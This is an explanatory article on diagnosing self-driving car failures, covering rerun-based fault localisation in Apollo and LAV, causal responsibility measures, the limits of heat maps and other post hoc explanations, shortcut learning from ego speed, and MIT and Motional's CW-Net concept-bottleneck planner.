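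In one example, a research driving system called LAV stopped in the middle of a roundabout for no apparent reason. When the tool removed a red truck ahead, the car drove on. A neural network in LAV uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and LAV brakes whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked a little like a red light, which raised the estimate to about 0.2. Raising the threshold prevented the stop.

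The rerun test shows that the threshold is a cause, but it isn't obviously the fault, because the network still partly mistakes a red truck for a red light. Someone still has to work out why a change prevents an accident. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that didn't apply to it, and the tool's remedy was to raise the same threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through real red lights. Feng and colleagues checked for new dangers by running 200 slightly altered versions of the original drives, and the cars completed their missions more often than before. But mission completion might not reveal that a car had become less likely to stop.

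The test set contained 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, collected from earlier research on Apollo and LAV. The tool found a responsible setting for ten of the types. Comparing the messages made the search practical by narrowing it to the suspect component's settings. That search took 1.7 hours on average, while a search of all 1,114 Apollo settings found nothing within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues attribute the two types of failure, which no setting could have prevented, to missing features. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind while it was stationary. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road.

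Feng and colleagues' tool and Wan and colleagues' tool seem to agree on one fault. Apollo did not drive between two stationary vehicles despite having enough room. Feng and colleagues' search prevented this by reducing the sideways gap that the planner requires from 0.6 to 0.2. Wan and colleagues compared the lines of code executed in a failing run and a passing run, which narrowed 400,000 lines to 53. They traced the problem to the same setting. The agreement is encouraging, although both teams took the case from the same earlier study and knew the expected answer.

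*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a recording of an accident without rerunning it. It discards the parts unrelated to the collision, which shortened the recordings by 62% on average, and checks the rest against safety rules based on California's traffic laws and driver's handbook. It then plots the planned distance against time to find wrong forecasts and unsafe plans.

The tool found at least one causal event in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo accidents (93.64%), but this figure doesn't measure how often it identified the right cause. The most common event was "vehicle out-of-control", which the tool found 103 times. If it counted this event at most once per recording, the event was present in every accident it explained, so it does little to distinguish one accident from another.

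A better test used 1,206 accidents from copies of Apollo with planted faults. The tool correctly identified the causal events in 96% of the accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86% of those triggered by planning errors. These are good results for a method that uses only recordings, and engineers could use it to choose which reruns to try first. It can't replace the reruns, because a rule violation that preceded a collision may have had no effect on the collision.

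### Could any planner have avoided it?

A tool that tests the planner by elimination will wrongly identify the planner as the cause of a collision that no planner could have avoided, because the collision still happens when every other component is perfect. The clearest case is a stationary car hit from behind by another vehicle. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues left such accidents out of the 110 in their study.

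An engineer can check whether a collision was avoidable by rerunning the event with other planners or trajectories. If one of them gets the car through safely, the collision was avoidable and the original planner needs attention. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures* (2020) applies these counterfactual tests to collisions in simulated traffic with varied driver behavior, so that developers can focus on planner defects.

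The alternative planner must obey the same limits as the original one. It can't brake harder than the tyres allow, and it can't use information that the car didn't have. A planner given advance information about events, such as a child running out from behind a van, could avoid almost any collision. Finding one safe trajectory within these limits proves that the collision was avoidable, but failing to find one after many attempts doesn't prove that it was unavoidable, because an untried trajectory might have worked.

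Whether the planner was at fault can depend on how hard the car is assumed to brake. In one of Sun, Poskitt and colleagues' accidents, Apollo was travelling at 39 km/h (10.83 m/s) and correctly forecast another car's path only when that car was less than 14 metres away. They say that Apollo no longer had the time and space to give way. A car travelling at speed v with braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Apollo would need about 7.3 metres at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and 14.7 metres at 4 m/s². They may well be right, because any delay in braking adds to these distances, the other car was moving, and their tool also reported skidding. But a rerun with the hardest possible braking would settle whether Apollo could still have given way.

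The result also depends on when the engineer starts the rerun. The same car had earlier decided to overtake near a junction. A rerun that starts at the last second may show an unavoidable collision, while one that starts three seconds earlier shows that the planner should not have been overtaking.

### What "responsibility" measures

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out which obstacles on the road caused a crash. The method treats the driving software as a closed box and doesn't identify a faulty component. The Brighter Side of News reported in *Why do self-driving cars crash?* (2026) that researchers at King's College London could use it to explain individual crashes with "orders of magnitude" less computation than a baseline method.

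An explanation here is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash without any others present, but no longer does so if any one of them is removed. If the tester removes an obstacle and the car hits a different one further on, that counts as a different failure, not the same crash. Obstacles that the car never observed can't be part of the explanation.

To find such a set, the method first estimates each obstacle's responsibility by removing obstacles at random and recording which removals change the outcome. An obstacle's responsibility is 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal changes the outcome, counting only groups in which every removal is needed. If removing the obstacle alone prevents the crash, its responsibility is 1. If the tester must also remove one other obstacle, the responsibility is 1/2. If the obstacle belongs to no such group, the responsibility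 is 0.

The same measure applies to the faults in the table above. If either of two faults is enough to cause a collision, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because the engineer has to correct both. Two faults that cause a collision only together have a responsibility of 1 each. The numbers don't always add up to 1, so they are not shares of blame. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses the similar term "degree of responsibility" for a different measure, which compares how much each road user's decisions contributed to a safety violation.

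The method starts with the obstacles that have the highest estimated responsibility and adds more until the crash happens again. It can then test every smaller combination to remove obstacles that aren't needed to reproduce the crash. Elimelech and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on 32 crashes of a simulated car on a track. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including the 200 (100 in the last column) used to estimate responsibility.

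| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search, smallest explanation | Guided search, no trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 105 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 105 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 109 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 109 |

With 15 obstacles, the guided search found an equally small explanation using about a third as many runs as trying everything. Without trimming, it needed only about a tenth as many, but its explanations had a median of 9.5 obstacles when three were enough. With six obstacles, it needed more runs than trying everything. Guided search therefore saves runs in crowded scenes, and the saving grows with the number of obstacles, but these results don't support the claim that it saves "orders of magnitude" for an equally good explanation.

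*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, refines the measure. The earlier version removed obstacles, which is a drastic change. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1. The new version moves obstacles instead and defines responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest total movement that changes the outcome. The five obstacles then scored 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, and the top three were the ones that reproduced the crash by themselves.

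On 1,500 failing drives in two simulators, the refined ranking generally led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one. Yaacov and colleagues also stress that one crash can have several minimal explanations, each made up of different obstacles, so the first one an engineer finds is correct but may not be the only one.

### Language models as diagnosticians

Some researchers use language models to diagnose planner failures. *DrPlanner* (2024) gives a language model a description of a planner and its trajectories, and the model returns a written diagnosis and repaired code. The system then evaluates the repaired planner and returns the result to the model for another attempt. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses language-model agents to work out what kind of training data a failing end-to-end planner lacks, generates driving videos to match, and retrains the planner on them.

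Researchers can show that the planner drives better after either system has changed it, which is useful but only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. A model might identify the wrong part of the code and still rewrite enough of it to remove the fault, and a planner may improve with extra training data even if the agents' explanation of the failure was wrong. To test the diagnoses themselves, researchers would have to plant faults, as Wan and colleagues did, and count how often the model identifies the right one before it repairs anything. They should also include some planners with no fault, to check whether the model reports one anyway.

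### From simulators to roads

Most of these results are open to the objection that they come from simulators and open-source software. Wan and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Sun, Poskitt and colleagues all used Apollo 7.0 with the same simulator, so their success rates are not three independent pieces of evidence about self-driving cars in general. Many of the faults were also planted, and planted faults tend to be cleaner than real ones. Feng and colleagues reply that companies keep their accident data to themselves and that staging real accidents is too expensive.

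Replacing one output and rerunning the event doesn't require Apollo. A company with a modular system can do it with its own logs and simulator. The hard part is getting the correct outputs. A simulator already has them, but for a real event someone has to label where the cyclist was, and that label can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues' two real-car cases suggest that the method can work outside a simulator, at least for perception, but two cases are too few to establish a success rate.

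End-to-end systems are a more serious limit, because they pass no separate messages for an engineer to replace. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in these systems their tool could still find the red truck by removing it from the scene, but couldn't show which part of the software to repair.

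## When do explanations added after the decision mislead?

Developers often use post hoc methods to find out why an end-to-end planner braked. These methods leave the trained network unchanged and compute an explanation from its inputs, its outputs and sometimes its internal values. The explanation misleads when it is plausible but doesn't reflect how the network reached its decision.

### What each method measures

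Suppose a planner receives camera images and commands the car to brake as it approaches a cyclist. The simplest heat maps use the gradient, which is how much the command would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. If the planner is already commanding full braking, slightly changing the cyclist's pixels may have no effect, so the map can stay dark over her even though the car would have driven on without her.

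Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Self-Driving*, argue that a heat map makes it very hard to work out which part of a model failed. A bright patch over a cyclist could appear whether the network recognised her and planned badly or mistook her for something else.

An attention map displays the weights that many networks use to set how much each patch of an image contributes to the next step. These weights are part of the network's calculation, so Atakishiyev and colleagues class built-in attention as an intrinsic explanation rather than a post hoc one. But later steps may discard what a heavily weighted patch contributed, so a large weight doesn't prove that the patch affected the braking.

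LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the planner around one decision. It hides random patches of the image, runs the planner on each altered image, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with images closer to the original counting more in the fit. The weights in that sum rank the patches. The ranking can mislead because it describes the surrogate, which may not match the planner even near this image. A different choice of patches can also change the ranking.

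SHAP divides the output among the inputs by adding them one at a time, in different orders, and averaging how much each one changes the output. Suppose the probability of braking is 0.1 without the cyclist or the car's speed, 0.5 with the cyclist alone, 0.3 with the speed alone and 0.9 with both. Adding the cyclist raises the probability by 0.4 if she comes first and 0.6 if she comes second, so her share is 0.5. The speed's share is 0.3, and together they account for the full rise of 0.8. The planner can't run without a speed, so "without the speed" has to mean "with some typical speed instead", and the shares depend on which speed the engineer considers typical.

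Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a planner that follows another car by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. The gap between the cars and their forward speeds influenced the planner's choice most, and their sideways speeds had little influence. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest removing the sideways speeds from the inputs. That may be a mistake, because sideways speed could matter a great deal when the leading car starts to leave the lane, even if it hardly matters while both cars stay in it.

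A generated caption comes from a separate model that receives the driving video and a question such as "Why did the car stop?" It has no access to the planner's calculations, so its answer is an informed guess, like a passenger's.

A counterfactual image shows a small change to the scene that would alter the decision, such as erasing a pedestrian. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence of a cause than a heat map or a caption. It can still mislead if the edit also changes something else, like a shadow.

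### Braking because the brake light is on

Developers train many end-to-end planners by imitation. The network receives recordings of an expert's driving and learns to output what the expert did. It may learn to output the correct actions by relying on cues that had nothing to do with the expert's decisions.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary networks. The first gets images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both imitate the recorded driving well. On the road, the second network brakes for pedestrians, but the first brakes only when the light is already on.

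Training doesn't catch this because the network makes so few mistakes on recorded driving. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. She is braking in 30 frames, and the light is already on in 29 of them. A network that brakes whenever the light is on makes only two mistakes, one in the first frame and one just after she releases the pedal. But when the network drives a real car, it has to start braking while the light is still off. It doesn't, so the light never comes on and the car never stops.

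*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the brake-light case to a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. The same hazard makes her keep braking, so the light predicts her braking without causing it.

De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. A network trained on these images predicted an expert's moves better than one trained on the original images, but it scored lower when it played.

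"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports another team's results from a realistic driving game, in which one network received the car's past positions and another didn't. The network with the history predicted the expert's driving better, but it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the network with the history also drove less far and needed someone to intervene more often.

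Their remedy was to run experiments on the possible causes. They trained one network that can work with any set of inputs switched off. Because *n* inputs give 2ⁿ such sets, they ran the network with only a sample of them and fitted a simple formula to the scores to estimate which inputs were the true causes.

### Planners that follow their own speed

A car's own speed can mislead a planner in the same way as the brake light. In recorded drives, a car going at 30 km/h is usually still going at about that speed a second later, whatever is in front of it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined how far this regularity explains good scores on nuScenes, where 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They trained a small network whose only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a driving command. It predicted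 the human driver's path with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a well-known end-to-end planner that also uses cameras.

They then changed VAD's inputs without retraining it. Blank camera images reduced its object-detection score to zero but raised its average error only to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and set the speed input to zero, detection worked normally but the error rose to 6.16 metres.

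The speed test alone would prove little, because any planner should use the car's speed, and a speed of zero is false information about a moving car. The blank-image test is more worrying, because VAD planned almost the same paths without any view of the road. Without images, though, its collision rate rose by about 64%, from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its paths crossed the edge of the road rose by about 50%, from 2.47% to 3.71%. Most of this decline does not show up in the average error.

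Tests on newer planners show a similar pattern. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, repeated the speed test on their own version of VAD and found a similar rise in error. In Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the planner's decisions move the car, its success rate fell from 16.91% to 3.45% when they set the speed input to zero.

They then built a planner called AdaptiveAD, which has one branch that interprets the scene without the speed and another that uses it. They say it depends much less on speed, but their tests with an input speed of zero give little support for this. In those tests, AdaptiveAD's error rose to 8.7 times its normal value, compared with 9.1 times for VAD, and its Bench2Drive driving score fell by 29.6 points, compared with 29.7 for VAD. AdaptiveAD did cope much better than VAD with an absurd input speed of 100 metres per second.

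He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested Impromptu-VLA, a model that receives a front camera image and a text record of the car's recent motion. Removing the image raised the model's error on recorded drives by only 7.1%, but lowered its safety score by 14.6% in a simulator of dangerous scenes, where the car acts on each plan. Testing only on recorded drives would therefore have understated how much the image mattered. The model also drove poorly with the image, colliding in 76.6% of scenarios.

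The table gives the average error in metres. The teams used different models and set-ups, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Planner | Normal inputs | No usable images | Speed set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, tested by Li, Yu and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.46 | 6.16 |
| VAD, tested by Tang and colleagues | 0.61 | – | 5.54 |
| AdaptiveAD, tested by Tang and colleagues | 0.47 | – | 4.08 |
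| Impromptu-VLA, tested by He and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.33 | – |

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a newer VLA model, on 120 real clips and measured planned movement along the road separately from sideways movement. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much on another 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement. An explanation that is right about why such a model steered may therefore be wrong about why it braked. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that images and motion history had the most influence on the trajectories of two VLA models, including Alpamayo-1.5, while their written reasoning had little or no effect.

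Explanations based on images can miss this dependence because the speed input isn't in the picture. A heat map of the camera image can assign influence only to pixels, and software often rescales the map so that the most influential pixel appears brightest. So the cyclist can appear bright even if all the pixels together have little effect on the braking. A search for a counterfactual image won't identify the speed as a cause either, because it changes only the image.

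### Does the heat map depend on the network?

A heat map may highlight a cyclist just because she has sharp outlines. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning by Adebayo and colleagues that the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines, can look like a sensible explanation even though it has nothing to do with the model's decision.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace the trained network's parameters with random values, either one layer after another until the whole network is random or in a single layer while the others stay trained, and compute the heat map again. A fully randomised network has learned nothing about cyclists, so if its map looks like the original, the method can't be showing what the trained network learned and is no use for debugging. A second test compares the trained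 network's heat map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels, which has learned no real connection between images and answers.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced heat maps that did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which tends to leave a clean outline of whatever is in the image. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by contrast, the maps from methods that leave gradients unmodified all changed when the researchers randomised the parameters.

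*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomisation test's result depends on the images. It uses constructed images with several objects, only one of which determines the correct answer. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. The images matter probably because almost any method will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. Street scenes contain many objects, so the original failures may not carry over to driving. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomisation tests to object detectors, which are closer to a car's perception than the image classifiers in the earlier work.

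Passing the randomisation test doesn't show that a map is right, because a map can depend on the model's parameters and still highlight the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that randomisation changed its own model's maps a great deal and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters.

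Revealing a false cue that nobody suspects is a harder test for an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on planted cues, then checked whether three kinds of post hoc explanation would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know about it (*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a false cue when it didn't. An engineer who already suspects the dashboard light can look for it in a heat map, but she is less likely to discover a cue she wouldn't recognise.

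### Masking and moving the highlighted region

An engineer can test a heat map by covering the region it highlights, running the network again and comparing the steering angles. She then covers an equally large region elsewhere in the image to check whether that changes the steering as much.

An attention map can overstate what a network used by highlighting parts of an image that did not affect its output. Kim and Canny found such regions when they tested a steering network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017). They masked each high-attention region in turn and kept it in the explanation only if masking it changed the predicted steering.

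In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia shifted parts of the image sideways to see how the steering changed. Shifting only the highlighted regions changed it almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions contained what the network used to steer. It doesn't show which object mattered most, because all the highlighted objects moved together.

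Masking can mislead too, because a covered image is unlike any the network was trained on. In tests by He and colleagues, shrinking the image by 90% and enlarging it again, which blurs it, cut Impromptu-VLA's safety score by 31.5%, more than twice the loss from removing the image. Shuffling blocks of visual information raised the score by 8%, perhaps because the model then drove more cautiously. Removing the image should have lowered the score most if the loss measured only how much the model relied on the image. Replacing the cyclist with plausible road is therefore a better test than covering her with a grey square.

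### Four combinations of action and explanation

Atakishiyev and colleagues tested a captioning model, Video-LLaVA, on six short clips that they had picked by hand. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three real drives. Its answers about three simulated drives were wrong, though some of those questions were designed to mislead it. For one clip, it mentioned a red traffic light when the scene had no traffic light.

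| Action | Explanation | Example | Meaning for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model correctly describes an ordinary drive. | There is no visible fault, but the planner may have acted for another reason. |
| Correct | Incorrect | The car turns right. When asked why it is turning left, the model answers that it is avoiding oncoming traffic. | The fault is in the explanation, and looking for one in the driving would waste time. |
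| Incorrect | Correct | In a hypothetical case, the car runs a red light and the explanation is that it should have stopped. | The car made an error, but the faulty component is still unknown. |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | The car runs a red light, and the model answers that the light turned green. | The explanation hides the error or suggests the wrong component. |

Atakishiyev and colleagues consider the last combination the most undesirable. The explanation "the light turned green" came from Video-LLaVA, which has no connection to the car's perception system, so it is not evidence of what that system reported. An engineer who overlooked this might conclude that the perception system had misread the signal.

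The first combination can also hide a fault, because an explanation only has to be plausible to count as "correct". A caption saying that Motional's test car had stopped for the cyclist would have counted as correct, and the engineers would have had no reason to investigate the planner.

### A car that was not there

Some networks have an extra output that converts their internal numbers into a picture people can read. Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues built a driving model of this kind. An encoder turns the camera image into a compact set of numbers. One decoder uses these to draw a segmentation map, which labels each pixel with a category such as road or car, and another uses them to draw a depth map. A separate driving module uses numbers from the encoder to produce the steering and acceleration.

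In one simulated test, set at sunset in soft rain, the self-driving car failed to set off along a straight road. The decoded segmentation map showed another car ahead, but none was there. The low sun was reflecting off the wet road, and Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues say the reflection can fool readers of their paper too. They conclude that perception caused the failure.

They may be right, since the decoders and the driving module both depend on the same encoder. The model also had no speed input, so a speed reading of zero could not have kept the car still. However, the driving module never receives the segmentation map. The decoder learned to draw cars from the encoder's numbers, and the driving module separately learned to drive from the same numbers, so a pattern that makes the decoder draw a car may have no effect on the driving. A classifier that runs beside a planner and names situations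 such as "close to cyclist" has the same weakness.

Painting out the reflection could have tested the diagnosis. If the car had then set off, that would have shown that the reflection was a cause of the failure, but not that the driving module treated the reflection as a car. A bright patch of road might have stopped the car for some other reason. Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues describe only this one failure and do not report such a test.

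### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on post hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A simple model used to explain a complex one can't match it in every case, because if it did, it could replace the complex model. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell when. Rudin also points out that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network does with them, so the maps for a right answer and an absurd one can look almost the same. She recommends models whose own calculations people can follow.

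Post hoc methods have an advantage for an engineer investigating a past event, because they work on the exact software that was running at the time. If the developers replace the planner with a more readable one, they will learn how the new planner decides but not why the old one braked. They will also have to check the new planner for new faults. A wrong explanation does limited harm if the engineer tests it by rerunning the planner without the highlighted object. Rudin's objection is stronger for safety drivers and passengers, who can't run that test.

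Rudin also disputes that a readable model has to perform worse. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the car industry generally sees a trade-off between safety and explainability. Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues' results give Rudin some support. Their model learned to produce the segmentation and depth maps before it learned to drive. It completed 62% of the hardest simulated drives, which were in an unfamiliar town and weather with other traffic, while a comparison model that learned only from driving data completed 16%. However, the gain may come from the extra labelled images and not from readability. The maps also made only the perception half of the model easier to inspect, because the driving module still turned the encoder's numbers into steering and acceleration without a readable step in between.

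## Can a planner be built to show what it decides on?

Researchers at MIT and Motional tried to get some of the benefit of Rudin's readable models while keeping most of an existing planner. They rebuilt only its last stage, so that it has to choose between trajectories using named situations such as "close to cyclist", and called the result the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Their paper, led by Eoin Kenny, appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. They also ran the system in a Motional test car with a safety driver.

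### From candidates to a choice

The original planner is a learned network that scores candidate trajectories. For each candidate, it encodes the scene and the trajectory as a list of numbers, which a final "reward" layer turns into a score.

CW-Net adds a concept layer between the lists and the scores. For a scene s and a candidate trajectory τᵢ, the calculation is:

zᵢ = E(s, τᵢ)

cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

rᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

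E is the original encoder, and zᵢ is the list of numbers it outputs. C is a concept classifier that estimates how likely each concept is to apply, as a number between 0 and 1. R′ is a new reward layer that replaces the old one and receives only the concept numbers. The car follows the candidate with the largest rᵢ, and a display shows the people on board which concepts are active.

The researchers freeze the encoder, which means that training leaves its parameters alone. They train the new parts with two losses, which are penalties that training tries to make small:

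L = L_drive + λ · L_concept

The driving loss grows as the wrapped planner's decisions differ more from the original planner's. The concept loss grows as C's outputs differ more from the labels. In the usual form of such a loss, an output of 0.9 for a concept that is present adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss, while an output of 0.2 adds about 1.61. The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the driving loss. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

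Because the encoder is frozen, C can identify only what the encoder has kept. If information about cyclists never reaches the encoder, training C won't produce a working cyclist unit. The wrapped planner differs from the original because it has a new reward layer, so MIT AeroAstro's description of CW-Net as leaving the original model unaltered is true only of the frozen layers.

### A worked example with three concepts

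In this invented example, a car is catching up with a cyclist and has two candidate trajectories. R′ is a simple weighted sum here, though a real one can be more complicated.

| Concept unit | Weight in R′ | A: carry on at 30 km/h | B: slow down behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to cyclist | −3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress | +1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
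| **Score** | | **−1.7** | **−0.4** |

The planner chooses B. To find out why, an engineer can set individual units to zero. If she sets "close to cyclist" to zero for both candidates, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.2, so the car carries on. If she sets only "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, the scores are −1.5 and −0.2, and the car still slows down. So the cyclist unit, not the stopped-vehicle unit, caused the choice. She can run this test instantly, without editing a camera image or building a simulation.

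The example also shows that she has to look at the rejected trajectory. The cyclist unit is only 0.2 for B, the chosen trajectory, because B keeps its distance from the cyclist. If she saw only B's units, she might conclude that the cyclist hardly mattered, even though the car slowed down because of the cyclist.

### When the classifier only watches

In a parallel version of CW-Net, the original reward layer still scores each candidate directly from zᵢ. The concept classifier also takes zᵢ as input, but its output only controls the display and doesn't affect the score. If the engineer sets the cyclist unit to zero in this version, the display changes but the car drives exactly as before.

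The parallel version's concepts are therefore correlated with the decision at best. The same is true of the decoded picture in which Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues saw a car that was not there. Tomov's claim of causal faithfulness depends on the decision passing through the concepts, so it can apply only to the version with the new reward layer.

Like other post hoc methods, the parallel version can still give an engineer clues about the planner that was really running.

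### How well it drives and how well it names

Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms in the researchers' benchmarks. That is a good result, since a planner that has to pass its decisions through a few dozen or even a few hundred named units might be expected to drive worse. But an average over many scenes can hide failures in rare ones. If cyclists appear in one scene in 200, a planner could get all of those scenes wrong and lose only half a percentage point.

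The system is much worse at naming concepts than at driving. In a 2024 draft of the paper, the classifier's mean precision across the concepts was 23%, meaning that when it reported a concept, it was right less than a quarter of the time on average. Its mean recall was 77%. The mean F1-score was 0.31 out of a possible 1, and the score for cyclists was 0.00.

Precision is low partly because the concepts are rare. Suppose a concept applies in 100 scenes out of 10,000, and the classifier finds 77 of them but also raises 258 false alarms. Its precision is 77 out of 335, or 23%, even though it gives the right answer in 97% of all scenes. Most of the times that the display shows the concept to a reader, the concept doesn't apply.

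The zero for cyclists probably has a simpler cause. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the experimental planner in the track test was not configured to take cyclists as an input. If the 2024 figures come from the same planner, the classifier had nothing to learn the concept from. A low reading on that unit would then correctly indicate that the planner ignored cyclists. But a badly trained unit would also read low, and a viewer couldn't tell from the display which was the cause.

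The 2024 figures do not support MIT AeroAstro's claim that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The published version may be better, but its supplementary results also show classification errors, according to The Rundown.

The same draft reports that the new reward layer ranked trajectories with 94% to 95% accuracy, even though the concept values it received were often wrong by their own labels. The draft's figures alone don't show how the layer managed this, so what follows is inference.

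One possibility is that most choices are easy. On an empty road, nearly any set of inputs will separate a sensible trajectory from a bad one, and a wrong cyclist unit does no harm. Another is that the units are better than their F1-scores suggest. If a unit outputs 0.6 near a cyclist and 0.55 elsewhere, a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't separate the two cases, but R′ can use the difference. A third is that the units may carry useful information unrelated to their names, which is the most troubling possibility for anyone who relies on the display.

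### What else a concept unit can carry

Researchers call this last problem concept leakage. It affects the whole family of concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then use them to predict the answer.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a well-known case where a model must tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from only two concepts. Suppose the concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". Neither is true of a 9 or a 0, so the true labels can't separate these two digits. But a 9 looks rather like a 4, so the classifier might score "is a 4" at 0.05 for the 9 and 0.001 for the 0. The next stage can learn that a slightly higher score for "is a 4" means odd, and so label the 9 correctly even though it isn't a 4.

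A planner can do the same. Suppose the "close to cyclist" unit reads 0.30 on wet roads and 0.25 on dry ones when no cyclist is near. R′ can learn to slow down in response to the extra 0.05. Anyone who then traced the braking to that unit would have found the right unit but would wrongly conclude from its name that the planner braked for a cyclist.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives exact definitions using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the final answer.

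- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The cyclist unit tells R′ more about, say, stopped vehicles than the true cyclist label would.
- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The cyclist unit tells R′ more about the right trajectory than the true label would.

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out either kind. The digit classifier above can be right about every 3 and every 4 and still leak.

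An obvious remedy is to round each unit to 0 or 1 before it reaches the next stage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" models. But rounding discards differences that a planner needs when it compares many similar trajectories. Three rounded units have only eight possible combinations, so they allow at most eight different scores. Suppose a third candidate in the worked example brakes a little later than B and has a cyclist value of 0.4. Rounding turns both 0.2 and 0.4 into 0, so the planner loses a distinction it should make.

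CW-Net's design has a related problem if its labels describe only the scene. The labels are then the same for every candidate trajectory, so a reward layer that received perfect labels would have to give every candidate the same score. Any preference would have to come from differences that the labels don't contain. Labels that also describe the trajectory, such as "close to cyclist if the car follows this path", avoid this problem.

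Rounding is more useful as a test. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information about the answer that the unrounded values give over the rounded ones. Motional's engineers could do something similar by rounding CW-Net's units on recorded scenes and counting how many choices change. They could also replace the units' values with the true labels. If the planner then drives better, R′ has learned to use the concepts as named, and if it drives worse, R′ was depending on something else.

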